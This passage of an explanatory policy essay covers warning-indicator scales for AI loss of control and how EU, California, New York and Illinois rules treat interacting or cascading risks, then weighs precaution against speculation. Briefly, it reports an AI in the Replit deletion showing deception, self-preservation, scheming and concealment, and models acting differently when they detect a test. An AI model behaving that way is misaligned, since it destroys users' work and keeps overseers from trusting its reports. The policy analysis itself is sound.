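Warning indicators can give people time to use the other safeguards. The Institute for Security and Technology distinguishes between *indicators*, the behaviours to watch for, and *indications*, documented cases of those behaviours. At level 1 of its scale, indications occur only in research or testing. Level 2 means isolated incidents in deployed systems, and level 3 means consistent patterns across several deployments. Level 4 means widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm. The institute does not say which level applies today.

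The levels can be hard to apply. The institute sees signs of deception, self-preservation and scheming in the Replit deletion. These three indicators, along with concealment and some harm, fit most of the description of level 4. But the deletion was also an isolated incident, which fits level 2, so two careful assessors could disagree about whether to raise a mild warning or a severe one.

A fall in indications may not mean that the risk has fallen, because some models behave differently when they detect a test. All seven indicators concern the behaviour of AI systems, so they could miss the outbreak chain, where the AI system may do exactly what officials ask. Officials would also need to track how many alerts are false and how long staff take to resume control. The institute warns that AI may act faster than people can respond, and that systems may already be in use at scale by level 4.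 A warning is therefore more useful if officials have decided in advance what they will do at each level.

### What laws require on interacting risks

The European Union's AI Act warns that one event "could lead to a chain reaction" affecting an entire city, field of activity or community (Holistic AI, *Recital 110*). The fuller text in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 110 Systemic risks of general-purpose AI models* lists this after weapons development, bias and disinformation, as a separate risk rather than a way for the others to combine. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not themselves impose duties.

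The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is more practical. Signing it is voluntary, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, but developers who sign agree to model each systemic risk, estimate its probability and severity, and take near misses into account. They must also decide whether each risk and "the overall systemic risk" are acceptable, with a margin for uncertainty. Judging the overall risk requires some view of how the separate risks combine, but developers choose their own criteria. They may also rate risks with words such as "moderate", which are hard to combine. Because each developer assesses risks from its own models, developers could overlook a chain that runs through several companies' models.

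California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. According to an analysis by the California Assembly, a catastrophic risk is one that a model will materially contribute to "a single incident" that kills or seriously injures over 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage to property. Ten separate incidents that killed ten people each would not qualify, despite the 100 deaths in total. A cascade might qualify if it counts as one incident. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* summarises the covered risks as help with weapons of mass destruction, autonomous crime and loss of control. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that the law focuses on these rather than on bias or misinformation, so the law leaves out two links in the outbreak chain.

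California's SB 53 has a broader test of causation than New York's RAISE Act as first proposed. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, that version of the RAISE Act covered only harm that was a "probable consequence" of a developer's activities. A model that contributed to the first step of a long cascade would meet California's test more easily.

The final RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois's SB 315 also requires annual independent audits from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). These duties apply to each developer separately, but the reports and audits could still reveal a common cause if a public agency compared them across companies.

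### Precaution and speculation

The European code invokes the precautionary principle for systemic risks that science cannot yet fully assess. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that "even a five percent probability" of the worst case should make loss of control a security priority. The case for precaution is strongest when the harm would be permanent, because people could not learn from it and try again, and conclusive evidence might not arrive until the catastrophe happens.

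The objection is that this lets whoever imagines the worst disaster set policy. In a simple expected-value calculation, a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people counts as much as 8,000 certain deaths. Counting future generations can make the figure thousands of times larger, so a probability that nobody can check can outweigh almost any measured harm. Speculation can also support the opposite policy, since strict controls on AI might delay a vaccine that would have stopped a pandemic, or give a few governments dangerous power.

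This is a good objection to tiny probabilities that lack evidence. But 5% is not tiny, so the dispute there is about whether the evidence supports it. The bowtie preprint shows why critics worry. It compares its 12.8% with the one-in-a-million risk levels in US and Canadian guidance on contaminated sites and concludes that governments should intervene immediately, but the 12.8% rests on loosely inferred inputs and an assumption of independence.

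The more a measure costs, the stronger the evidence needed to justify it. Suppose a programme of backups and drills costs $100 million a year and would halve the damage from a $100 billion disaster. It pays for itself if the disaster has more than a 0.2% chance of happening each year. If it also saves $80 million a year in losses from ordinary outages, the threshold drops to 0.04%. A $20 billion programme with the same effect on the disaster and no other benefits would need a 40% chance. This supports acting early on cheap measures that also help with everyday failures, much as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

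The calculation helps less with a permanent loss of control, because people disagree on how to value it. Advocates of expensive precautions can still say which chain of events they fear and which of its links could be tested now. Unless they do, no one can tell whether a precaution would break the chain.
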